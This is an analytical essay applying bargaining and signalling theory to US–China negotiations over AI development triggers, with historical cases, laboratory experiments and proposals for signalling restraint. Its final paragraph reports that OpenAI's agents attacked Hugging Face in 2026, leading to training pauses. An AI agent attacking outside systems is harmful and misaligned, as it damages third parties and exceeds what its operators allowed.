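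Sometimes it is best to reveal part of a secret. In another of Renault's games, the informed player earns nothing in the long run if it uses its knowledge fully or ignores it, but it can earn 1 per round by using it partly. It chooses one of two actions at the start, with a three-quarters chance of picking the one that matches the truth, and repeats that action forever. The opponent's belief moves from even odds to three to one, which leaves enough doubt for the informed player to exploit.

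One general result covers both games. Let u(p) be what the informed player can earn per round without revealing anything, when the opponent puts the probability of one of the two possible games at p. By revealing part of its secret at the start, the player can split p into several beliefs that average p, and then earn the average of u at those beliefs. The most it can earn this way is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that never falls below u, and no other strategy earns more in the long run. In the second game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 and 1 at both p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, so splitting even odds into those two beliefs earns the player 1 per round. Sorin explains in *Reviews and Comments* that in a shorter game of n rounds, the informed player can earn at most C/√n per round more than cav u(p), where C is a constant that depends on the game.

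In trigger talks, B's decision to accept or reject a proposal depends on its secret, so each decision can reveal something about it. Suppose A offers a trigger that would give B 0.2. Only a weak B prefers that to racing, so accepting would show that B is weak, and A could then press harder in later talks about inspections or chips. So a weak B that expects many such talks may refuse an offer that is better than no deal. B can also reveal a secret by using it outside the talks. If it uses an unreleased model for cyber operations, A may infer from those operations that the model exists.

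The box games are zero-sum and repeated indefinitely. States negotiating a trigger, by contrast, can gain together, and if they expect to negotiate only once, they have less reason to protect a secret. The last of the agency papers covers games in which both sides can gain. According to Sorin, it shows that players may fail to cooperate in equilibrium even when cooperation is possible and better for both, because of incomplete information, a lack of trust and the possibility of cheating.

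### Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons

The Soviet missile claims of 1957 to 1961 are a clear case of overstatement. In November 1957, Nikita Khrushchev told an American reporter that the Soviet Union had missile superiority and challenged the United States to a "shooting match" to prove it, according to HISTORY.com's *Nikita Khrushchev challenges United States to a missile “shooting match”* (2009). He made another public claim about the missiles in February 1959. Outsiders could not easily check these claims because Soviet security hid almost all of the industry behind the missile programme, as the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* describes.

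American estimates of the Soviet missile force were far too high. In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1960. By early 1960, the CIA expected 36 by the end of that year, and the Air Force still expected more. The Soviet Union had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and it never had more than the United States during the period.

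Satellites gradually ended the bluff. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but American intelligence had no definitive proof until late 1961. In the meantime, Air Force generals could keep arguing the worst case. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that the official estimate of September 1961 cut the estimated number of operational Soviet missiles from 140–200 to 10–25, which was still too high.

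The theory predicts this from a weak state whose claims bind it to nothing. No treaty tied any duty to the number of Soviet missiles, so k was close to zero. It is less clear that the bluff helped the Soviet Union. The Western powers stayed in Berlin, and the boasts fed American fears of falling behind. Soon after taking office in 1961, President Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, the kind of counter-measure that gives a state reason to understate its strength. American officers whose budgets depended on a Soviet threat had an interest in believing the boasts, which unintentionally helped Khrushchev. An American AI company that wants to avoid limits has a similar interest in believing Chinese boasts.

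Before 2003, Iraq had reasons both to understate and to overstate its weapons. If it admitted to banned weapons, it would face continued sanctions or an invasion, but doubt about whether it had disarmed might deter Iran. In December 2002 Iraq formally declared that it had no banned weapons, and after the invasion the occupying forces found no stockpiles. The declaration had done Iraq little good because an armed Iraq would have made the same one. It was also reasonable to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995.

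Iraq nevertheless cooperated only grudgingly with the inspectors, and some observers think Saddam Hussein wanted to keep other countries uncertain about Iraq's weapons. That explanation fits the mixed incentives well but is partly speculative. Pride, or a fear that inspectors would pass on military secrets, could also explain the obstruction.

Iraq's case probably resembles trigger talks more closely than Khrushchev's does, because Iraq's declarations had consequences under an inspection regime and it had more than one audience. An AI company may likewise want investors to think that AI does most of its research, and inspectors to think that the share is still below the trigger. The rival state, which can read both statements, has little reason to believe either.

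### Whether states know their own capability

In the running example, B knows its own type, but a real government might not. The companies hold the data, so a government relies on each laboratory to report how much of its research AI leads. The laboratory could overstate the figure to attract investors or understate it to postpone the duties, and officials could pass on either misstatement in good faith.

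Outsiders' measurements are also uncertain. METR's June 2026 estimates of the time horizon of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranged from 11 hours to over 270, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, more than twice the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. Inspectors might still be able to rank the two countries by testing their models the same way, since some of the errors would then affect both equally.

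This uncertainty makes honest mistakes look like lies. Suppose an American laboratory reports a time horizon of 11 hours in good faith, and Chinese analysts who test the same model measure 100 hours. The analysts may conclude that the Americans are understating the figure to postpone their duties, and the Americans could not easily prove otherwise.

However, shared ignorance can make a deal easier. Suppose neither state knows whether B is strong or weak, and both think the chances are even. B expects 0.35 from a race on average, and A expects 0.65. With a racing cost of 0.1 each, their no-deal values are 0.25 for B and 0.55 for A, so A will concede up to 0.45. Any share for B between 0.25 and 0.45 suits both states, whereas no single share worked when B knew its own type.

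This is an argument for negotiating early, before either government has good measurements of its own laboratories. But the agreement may not hold once they learn how strong B is. Suppose they agree on 0.35 for B and 0.65 for A. If B turns out to be strong, racing is worth 0.4 to B, so B would do better by leaving the agreement. If B turns out to be weak, racing is worth 0.7 to A, so A would do better by leaving.

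## When bluffing makes agreement impossible

When only B knows its own type, a state that wants a deal may still choose to risk losing it. If both states have private information and would lose fairly little by racing, no negotiating procedure can guarantee an agreement. The numbers below illustrate the theory and are not estimates.

### The risk in a hard offer

Suppose A makes one final offer, a trigger that gives B some share of the advantage, and the race continues if B refuses. Racing lowers each state's payoff by 0.1, as before, so a strong B accepts a share of 0.4 or more and a weak B accepts 0.1 or more.

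A has only two offers worth considering, 0.4 and 0.1. If A offers 0.4, both types of B accept and A keeps 0.6 for certain. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B refuses and A gets 0.4 from the race. Any offer in between gives a weak B more than it needs to accept, while a strong B still refuses. Any offer above 0.4 gives both types more than they need.

Let q be the probability that B is strong. A's expected payoff from the hard offer of 0.1 is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.9 − 0.5q. When q is below 0.6, this is more than the 0.6 A would get from an offer that B would certainly accept. At even odds, A makes the hard offer and expects 0.65, and the talks fail half the time. A takes this risk knowingly, because the safe offer would give a weak B 0.3 more than necessary.

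A faces this choice only because B might bluff. If A could trust B's word, it would offer 0.4 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one, and the talks would never fail. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A's expected payoff would then be 0.75 instead of 0.65. A strong B gets 0.4 whether it settles or races, so in this example A bears the whole loss from not knowing B's strength.

A higher racing cost makes A more cautious but doesn't stop it from gambling. At a cost of 0.2, some triggers suit A and both types of B, but A still makes the hard offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below about 43 per cent.

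The gamble depends on B believing the offer is final. If A would offer 0.4 after B refused 0.1, even a weak B would refuse 0.1 and wait. Governments may find it hard to make a final offer convincing, since they can always reopen the talks. Still, B can't count on a better offer later, because waiting rules out the early triggers it prefers.

The outcome also depends on who proposes the terms. Suppose an outside body proposes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and each state can only accept or race. A expects 0.7 − 0.3q from racing a B of unknown type, so it accepts if q is at least one third.

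| Chance that B is strong | A makes the final offer | An outside body proposes 0.4 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A offers 0.1 and a strong B refuses | A refuses |
| Between 1/3 and 0.6 | A offers 0.1 and a strong B refuses | Both accept |
| Above 0.6 | A offers 0.4 and B accepts | Both accept |

In the middle row, A would accept terms it wouldn't offer, so a different procedure would lead to agreement. In the top row, A is so confident of facing a weak rival that it prefers the race to any trigger a strong B would accept.

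### When both states have secrets

In real talks, each government would be unsure how strong the other is. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other, and knows only its own type. A race between equals gives each 0.5. If a strong state races a weak one, the strong state gets 0.8 and the weak one gets 0.2. Each still loses 0.1 by racing.

| A | B | A's no-deal value | B's no-deal value | Shares for B that suit both |
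|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Every row has a deal that suits both states. A strong state doesn't know which row it is in, so it expects 0.55 from a race, the average of 0.4 and 0.7. A weak state expects 0.25.

Bluffing defeats the obvious procedure, in which both states declare their types and settle in the middle of the matching range. If both are honest, a strong state gets 0.65 on average and a weak one gets 0.35. But a weak state that claims to be strong also gets 0.65, so both types will claim to be strong and each state will get half. A strong state can expect 0.55 from racing, so it will reject the agreement.

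A more elaborate procedure has the same problem if it must always prevent a race. If the talks never end in a race, what a state gets depends only on how it behaves in them. A weak state can behave as a strong one would, so it must get at least as much on average. A strong state must average at least 0.55, because it can always refuse every offer and race. Each state therefore needs an average of at least 0.55 whatever its type, so the two together need at least 1.1, but they have only 1 to divide.

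The risk of failure normally deters a weak state from bluffing, because a bluff that ends in a race hurts it more than it would hurt a strong state. A procedure that rules out failure removes this deterrent.

The problem disappears if racing lowers each state's payoff by at least 0.15. A strong state then expects no more than 0.5 from a race, so every type of state would accept a trigger worth 0.5 to each side.

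The threshold of 0.15 depends on how much the states are hiding. If a strong state could expect only 0.6 against a weak one, instead of 0.8, a racing cost of 0.05 would be enough. The threshold also depends on how likely each state is to be strong. If that probability were 0.9, a strong state would expect to meet an equal, and a racing cost of 0.03 would be enough. If it were 0.1, a strong state would be nearly certain of having the advantage, and the cost would have to reach 0.27. An agreement that every type must accept is therefore especially hard to reach when a secret breakthrough is unlikely but very large, because the few laboratories that had made one would be confident of winning.

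### Results that hold for any procedure

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known impossibility result about bargaining. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them but not to the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in continuous ranges that overlap, so the buyer sometimes values the object more than the seller and sometimes less. If neither trader can be forced to take part and no outsider adds money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. The seller gains by overstating the object's value and the buyer by understating it, so they miss some worthwhile trades.

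That theorem doesn't settle the case of triggers. Its conclusion can fail if each trader has only two possible values. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) gives an example with a fully efficient equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that the traders don't know whether they can gain from trade. If they did know, some procedure would always get them to trade. Two states that both know racing is costly also know that they can gain from an agreement, which suggests that they should always be able to reach one.

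*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) shows why states may still fail to agree. Traders in the standard model can sign a binding contract before they know its final terms, but states can reject an agreement at any stage, using what they have learned from the talks. One state's secret strength also changes what the other would get from a fight, whereas a seller's secret doesn't change what the object is worth to the buyer.

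These results cover any form of negotiation, including summits, rounds of counter-offers and arbitration, because they rely on a theorem called the revelation principle. In an equilibrium of any procedure, each type of state follows its best strategy. A neutral clerk could instead ask each state for its type and carry out the strategy that this type would have followed. Lying to the clerk would have the same effect as following another type's strategy, and in equilibrium no state gains by doing that. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which states report their types truthfully. So if no truthful scheme can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

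Fey and Ramsay assume that both states know the costs of war and that their private strengths are independent. The critical total cost is A's average chance of winning when A is as strong as it can be, minus A's average chance when B is as strong as it can be. In the example these are 0.65 and 0.35, so the critical total cost is 0.3, or 0.15 for each state. A procedure with voluntary agreements can always avoid war if and only if the total cost is at least this high. One such procedure offers the same fixed terms to every type.

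Even above the critical cost, many procedures fail to guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a model by the political scientist William Reed in which A makes a final offer and only B knows A's chance of winning. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 0.8. Some procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' costs total at least 0.15, but the costs must total at least 0.3 before A will make an offer that every type of B accepts.

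Uncertainty about a rival's cost of war is much less harmful. If both states know A's chance of winning, p, an arbitrator can propose giving A a share p and B the rest. Each state accepts, whatever its cost, because fighting would give it the same share on average, minus that cost.

For example, suppose both states know that they are equally strong, but racing could reduce B's payoff by either 0 or 0.2. Both states would always accept a trigger that gives each half, but talks may still fail if A makes the final offer. A can offer B 0.5, which B will accept in either case, or 0.3, which B will accept only if racing would reduce its payoff by 0.2. If racing would reduce A's payoff by 0.1, A will offer 0.3 unless there is at least a two-thirds chance that racing would not reduce B's payoff. This failure comes from letting A make the final offer, so the states can avoid it by choosing another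 procedure. But if strength is private and racing would reduce payoffs only slightly, changing the procedure can't remove the risk of failure.

Having inspectors measure each side's capability would therefore make bargaining easier, even if neither state could tell how much the other feared the race.

If a bargaining procedure always produces agreement, a state's expected share can't depend on how strong or afraid it secretly is, and the terms can depend only on public information. A government that expects its secret strength to earn it better terms is therefore relying on some risk that bargaining will fail.

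**Correlated types.** The calculations so far assume that the two states' types are independent. But the states can't both win the same race, so if A's prospects are good, B's are usually poor. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay 2008) examines this case. In its model, each state knows its own no-deal value, and all pairs of values that add up to less than 1 are equally likely. A state with a value of 0.6 therefore knows that its rival's is below 0.4.

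This makes some lies detectable, since two claims that add up to more than 1 can't both be true. But if being caught leads only to a race, the liar still gets its true no-deal value. For honesty to be worthwhile in a procedure that always reaches agreement, a state with no-deal value w would have to get at least (1 + w)/2 on average. Averaged across all cases, that is at least two thirds for each state, so the two would again need more than the total of 1 available.

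The result changes if a third party can punish the states. In Fey and Ramsay's scheme, if the two states make claims that can't both be true, each receives a penalty as large as the whole prize. Telling the truth then becomes each state's best strategy. The states would have to give up in advance the right to walk away from the outcome. No institution could impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

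Milder penalties that only shrink the prize don't help. If a mediator tries to discourage bluffing by making the terms for strong states less attractive, those states have even more reason to leave. A subsidy does help, and in the example with two-sided uncertainty it would need to be 0.1, the amount by which the states' demands exceed the prize. It is hard to think of an outsider rich enough to pay two superpowers to stop racing. The superpowers might create the surplus themselves by tying the trigger to something that benefits both, such as tariff cuts, but this works only if they would not make the cuts without an agreement on AI.

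These results assume that private information affects what a state gets from a war but not what it gets from a settlement. A freeze violates this assumption if it preserves a state's existing lead regardless of what the state has claimed.

If a trigger preserves one third of the advantage that a strong state would gain by racing a weak one, the strong state gets 0.6 against a weak rival and 0.5 against an equal. Its average is 0.55, the same as it expects from racing at a cost of 0.1. Every type would therefore accept this trigger, without having to declare its type. A strong state would accept a freeze more readily if it preserved more of the advantage. The impossibility result therefore threatens a joint freeze less than it threatens agreements that redistribute the advantage, such as those that share technology or impose the same ceiling on everyone.

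### Why an offer is evidence about the state that makes it

An offer can look attractive until the other side considers who would make it. Suppose B is strong and doesn't know A's type. B expects 0.55 from a race, so an offer of 0.6 seems worth taking. But a strong A would never make that offer, because either type of B would accept it, leaving A with 0.4 when A could expect 0.55 from racing. B can conclude that A is weak. Racing a weak A is worth 0.7 to B, so B refuses.

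This is why Fey and Ramsay require an agreement to remain better than war after each state has drawn conclusions from the terms. A weak A that wants a deal with a strong B has to offer at least 0.7, because any smaller offer that reveals A's weakness also raises the minimum B will accept.

Acceptance can be just as revealing. Suppose racing lowers each state's payoff by 0.2, well above the threshold of 0.15, and both must simultaneously accept or reject a trigger that gives each half. If both expect every type to accept, a strong state gets 0.5 by accepting and only 0.45 on average by racing, so every type accepts.

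But the states may instead expect strong types to refuse. Only weak states then sign, so a strong state could reach a deal only with a weak rival. The deal would give it 0.5, while racing that rival would give it 0.6. It therefore refuses, and the talks fail three times out of four. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same procedure, so two governments could lose a workable deal because each takes willingness to sign as a sign of weakness.

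Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". At the two governments' AI talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended.

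Beijing could interpret an American proposal for limits in several ways. Washington might expect China to overtake the United States, in which case China would do better to wait. Washington might have chosen terms that keep China behind. Or it might be afraid of its own models, which would give China a reason to worry too. The proposal would look much the same in each case, but only the last should make Beijing more willing to sign. This distrust can arise without hostility or mistakes, although both are common in US–China relations.

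American officials are just as suspicious of Chinese statements. China says it is focusing on practical applications rather than artificial general intelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the field ask whether this is a "fake out" to cover for a programme hidden in the mountains. The newspaper also describes a worry that Beijing will say it is behind to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Swiss talks, thinks China really is behind. He points out that the heads of its leading laboratories have complained openly about a lack of computing power.

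If Remler is right, a Chinese proposal for an early trigger would be sincere, but it would also confirm to Washington that China needs a deal. Washington could then hold out for a later trigger. If the Chinese government foresees this, it may prefer to propose nothing.

An offer reveals least when a state would make it whatever its type. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A government might want that whether it was ahead or behind in AI, so neither government revealed much by agreeing. Proposals about accidents probably reveal little too. Proposing a trigger level reveals more, because the leader and the follower want different levels.

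### How often people fail to agree in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by paying volunteers to bargain. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991), pairs of people had to divide a sum of money, the "pie". One player knew its size and the other knew only the odds of each possible size. The experimenters called a failure to agree a "strike", because a trade union that doesn't know a company's profits faces the same problem.

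The pie had two possible sizes, and the players could communicate freely. The theory predicts strikes over the small pie when the ratio of the small pie to the large one is less than the probability of a large pie. If both sizes are equally likely, it predicts strikes with pies of $1 and $6, where the ratio is one sixth, but not with pies of $5 and $6, where the ratio is five sixths.

The reasoning is the same as for A's hard offer. An uninformed player can always get a deal by asking for slightly less than the small pie. Asking for slightly less than the large pie gets more money if the pie is large, but no deal if it is small. Announcing that the pie is small doesn't help, since this is cheap talk that the informed player could use whatever the pie's size.

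Forsythe and colleagues compared treatments where the theory allows strikes with treatments where it rules them out. The theory's condition for when strikes are possible was very helpful in explaining when they occurred. The players differed considerably in altruism and attitudes to risk, which the theory assumes everyone knows, but the main conclusions seemed to hold despite these differences.

*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) reports a later experiment that measured failure rates for a wider range of pies. 110 people at two Californian universities each played 120 rounds. The pie was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, and only one of the two players knew the amount. The players had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment by moving markers on a screen, and both got nothing if they failed.

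They derived two sets of predictions. In one, the players avoid every failure that the theory doesn't require and share the larger pies unequally. In the other, they insist on equal shares and so accept more failures.

| Size of pie | Observed failures | Predicted, efficiency first | Predicted, equal shares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| $2 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| $3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
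| $4 | 31% | 0% | 29% |
| $5 | 27% | 0% | 14% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Failures became rarer as the pie grew, as both versions predict, but statistical tests rejected the exact figures each version gives. A player with a $1 pie resembles a strong B, because neither can accept much less than it asks for. A player with a $6 pie who claims it is small resembles a weak B who bluffs. In both the experiment and the theory, failures are most common among players whose claims are true.

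Private information probably doesn't explain all of these failures. Pairs failed to agree on 19 per cent of the $6 pies, where neither version predicts any failures. Camerer and colleagues mention older experiments in which 10 to 20 per cent of pairs failed to agree although theory predicted no failures, often because the two players favoured different ideas of fairness. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, also found frequent strikes when both players had complete information, and they didn't disappear with practice. The ten-second limit probably contributed too, since players made more than half of their deals in the last two seconds.

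These experiments are a better test of A's gamble than of the impossibility result. A fixed payment of 40 cents to the uninformed player would have left both players better off than if they had failed to agree, whatever the size of the pie. The pairs who failed had passed up a safe deal in the hope of a better one. The hidden information was also the milder kind, because the size of the pie, unlike B's strength, didn't change what the uninformed player got if the talks failed.

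When both players have private information, how they communicate seems to strongly affect how often they agree. In the studies that Camerer and colleagues review, people who met face to face or could freely exchange messages disagreed less often than theory predicts. When each player could make only a single offer, disagreements were more common and the predictions held up surprisingly well. Even then, players can capture a large part of the possible gains from trade, as they did in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, which also gave them incomplete information.

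This is mildly encouraging for governments, which can talk for as long as they like. But some of the volunteers' success may come from altruism or a reluctance to lie to someone's face over a few dollars. Negotiators who believe national survival is at stake will probably be less generous and more willing to lie.

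## Costly signals and whether a bluffer would copy them

A strong state can try to back up its claims by doing something expensive, which game theorists call a costly signal. Its rival learns something from the action only if the expense is worthwhile for a state whose claim is true but not for a bluffer.

In the running example with a racing cost of 0.1, the two states again settle in the middle of the range that fits A's belief about B. A strong B gets 0.5 if A believes it is strong. If A believes it is weak, A concedes at most 0.3, so B refuses and gets 0.4 from the race. Convincing A is therefore worth 0.1 to a strong B, while passing for strong is worth 0.3 to a weak B, as before. So the signal must cost a strong B at most 0.1 and a weak B at least 0.3.

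An action that costs both types the same amount can't meet that condition. At a cost of 0.1, a weak B would copy it and still come out 0.2 ahead. At a cost of 0.2, only a weak B would gain from taking it. B needs an action that costs a weak state at least three times as much as a strong one, such as matching its rival's best model, which is much harder for a state whose laboratories are a year behind.

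A more dangerous race makes it easier to find a signal that a weak B won't copy. A strong B escapes the race by convincing A, so its gain equals its own racing cost, while a weak B's gain stays at 0.3. If the racing cost is 0.2, the signal only needs to cost a weak B one and a half times as much as it costs a strong B. If the racing cost is 0.3, both types gain the same amount from convincing A, so the signal only needs to cost a weak B slightly more.

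These figures assume that the states share the gains from a deal. If A makes a final offer instead, a strong B has no reason to signal, because it gets 0.4 whether it settles or races. A weak B would still give up as much as 0.3 to pass for strong, because A would then offer it 0.4 instead of 0.1. Only bluffers want to signal, so A should ignore any signal it sees.

A is the one that would benefit from an honest signal, since knowing B's type is worth 0.1 to A at even odds. A could promise 0.45 to a B that shows it is strong, and both would gain if sending the signal lowered a strong B's payoff by less than 0.05 and deterred a weak B from sending it. But once B has shown its strength, A does better by going back to 0.4. A government that wants its rival to reveal private information therefore has to give up some bargaining power first, in a way it can't easily reverse.

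### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money on something like mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they don't follow through, such as punishment by voters for backing down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Separating these two differences gives four combinations, and Quek called the two new ones instalment costs and reducible costs.

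| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example in trigger talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A government makes a laboratory hold back a finished model for three months and lose the sales |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A president vows on television to reject any trigger below 50 per cent |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | A state binds itself to fund a joint testing institute for ten years, whatever happens in the talks |
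| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A state that threatens to race builds the power stations it would need |

Tying one's hands is risky because it works by removing choices. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either of his two signals and then failing to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. The president in the table might win a later trigger by making the vow. But if the other side can't go above 45 per cent, he may have to reject terms that he would have accepted before the vow.

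Reducible costs make a threat more credible by lowering the remaining cost of carrying it out. If a strong B has already incurred half of its racing cost of 0.1, racing will add only 0.05, so B will refuse any share below 0.45 instead of 0.4. This helps B bargain, but it also shrinks the range of triggers that both states would accept.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which was expensive to keep up and hard to abandon. He also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. The evacuation and the hospital order would both have made a war less costly, though neither would have helped to win a battle, and Quek counts them as reducible costs. The hospital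 report was among the last intelligence to reach Khrushchev before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. A state in trigger talks might do something similar by protecting its electricity grid against cyberattacks that it would face only if the race went on.

A state may be trying to signal capability (it would do well in a race), resolve (it is willing to go without a deal), or restraint (it would not use a lead to coerce its rival). This matters because a single action can help with one of these and hurt another. New power stations suggest capability and resolve but make restraint harder to believe. A pause in training may suggest restraint, but it may also suggest fear, and a state that seems afraid of the race gets worse terms.

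### Why restraint is hard to signal

Restraint matters in trigger talks because a late trigger leaves the leader with most of its lead, and the follower must consider what the leader would do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* analyses an extreme case in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. According to the paper, it is very uncertain whether AI could give any state such an advantage, but a rival that believed this was about to happen might start a preventive war.

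In the paper's models, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader chooses a signal of cost m. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains an advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Each side loses f in a preventive war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses L, which is more than f. An aggressive leader gains V from exploitation, and a restrained leader gains nothing. If there is no war and no exploitation, both sides get zero. For illustration, let f be 0.3 and V and L both be 1.

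**Sunk costs.** A restrained leader will accept a cost of up to 0.3 for a signal that prevents a war, because the war would cost it that much. An aggressive leader will accept up to V + f, or 1.3, because avoiding the war also lets it exploit its advantage. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive leader is therefore too costly for the restrained one. As with a weak B in the running example, the bluffer has more to gain than the honest type, but here the cost is by definition the same for both types, so no signal can separate them. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

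With a tied-hands signal, the leader promises restraint and loses m only if it breaks the promise. Both types will promise, because otherwise the rival attacks, so the promise doesn't reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader then breaks the promise if m is less than V, which is 1 here. If m is at least V, the penalty makes even an aggressive leader better off keeping the promise, so the rival can safely hold back against either type.

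A promise can separate the types only in a strange case. An aggressive leader may worry that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If it fears this at least as much as a preventive war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V + f, it would rather fight at once than promise restraint. The rival would then know that a leader who refused to promise was aggressive, but the refusal would come with a war.

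A penalty as large as V has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a state in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that seems large today may be small to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger.

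A leader could instead use a reducible cost by putting something valuable in escrow with a third party, which returns it only if the leader behaves. Like the penalty for a broken promise, the deposit has to be worth at least V. Escrow has the advantage of not depending on voters or the goodwill of other states.

However, if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for it. One way around this is to deposit something the leader can use in the meantime. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Another way is to return the deposit some years after AI development passes an agreed threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Repayment would then depend on an automation trigger, and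 the two sides would have to agree on how to measure it.

Setting the size of the deposit is just as difficult. A sum that Congress would approve today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests deposits that grow with the American economy, or prized historical artefacts, which AI can't make more abundant. An aggressive leader might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to attack the holder and the rival at the same time.

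A related proposal would punish the leader automatically, for example by cutting power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A more severe punishment gives the leader more reason to worry that a rival will fake the evidence that triggers it.

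These models assume that a restrained leader stays restrained, but governments change, and people may want different things once they have overwhelming power. If a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p, the rival expects to lose pL by holding back, so it holds back only if p is at most f/L, or 30 per cent in the example. The paper applies this condition to promises backed by a penalty, but it seems to matter only when the penalty is too small. If the penalty m is at least V, a leader who turns aggressive still loses by breaking the promise, though a successor who values dominance at more than V might not.

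All of this assumes that the rival is sure the leader will get a decisive advantage, which is unrealistic. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage and a 70 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive. It expects to lose 0.35 by waiting, so it attacks. It would hold back if something lowered its estimate of the chance that the leader is aggressive to 60 per cent.

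*Demonstrating Restraint* recommends combining several weaker measures that might shift a rival's beliefs by that much. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and give Congress more say over first strikes. It could also bar AI-designed weapons from the most secret class of weapons programme, which only a few members of Congress know about. But new rules on AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to conclude that such weapons were coming.

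A trigger could make the problem easier, because it limits what the leader has to promise. Under a joint freeze that preserves a lead of a few months, the leader might gain only 0.1 by using its lead to coerce its rival, so a deposit worth 0.1 would be enough. A later trigger lets the lead grow and requires a larger deposit, so a leader that insists on a late trigger should expect its rival to ask for more security in return.

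### Model releases and the pauses of 2026

AI companies often do expensive things in public, and a rival government could treat some of these actions as signals. To judge whether an action is a credible signal, the government should ask what a bluffer would have lost by doing the same.

Releasing a model is a fairly good signal of capability, because a weak laboratory can't release a model as good as its rival's unless it has one. But it can make its model look as good for less money, such as by training it on a stronger model's answers or by spending more computing power on each test question than customers could afford. How much a bluffer would have to spend depends on how closely the other side can examine the model. Releasing a model may cost a strong laboratory nothing, since customers pay to use it, although competitors can also learn from it.

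Releasing a model shows only that a laboratory has one at least that capable. It doesn't show whether the laboratory is keeping back a better one, or what share of its research AI leads, which is what a trigger would measure. A state can therefore use a release to support a claim that it is strong, but it can't show that it is behind by releasing a mediocre model, because a strong state could release the same one.

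The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may be signals of restraint. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

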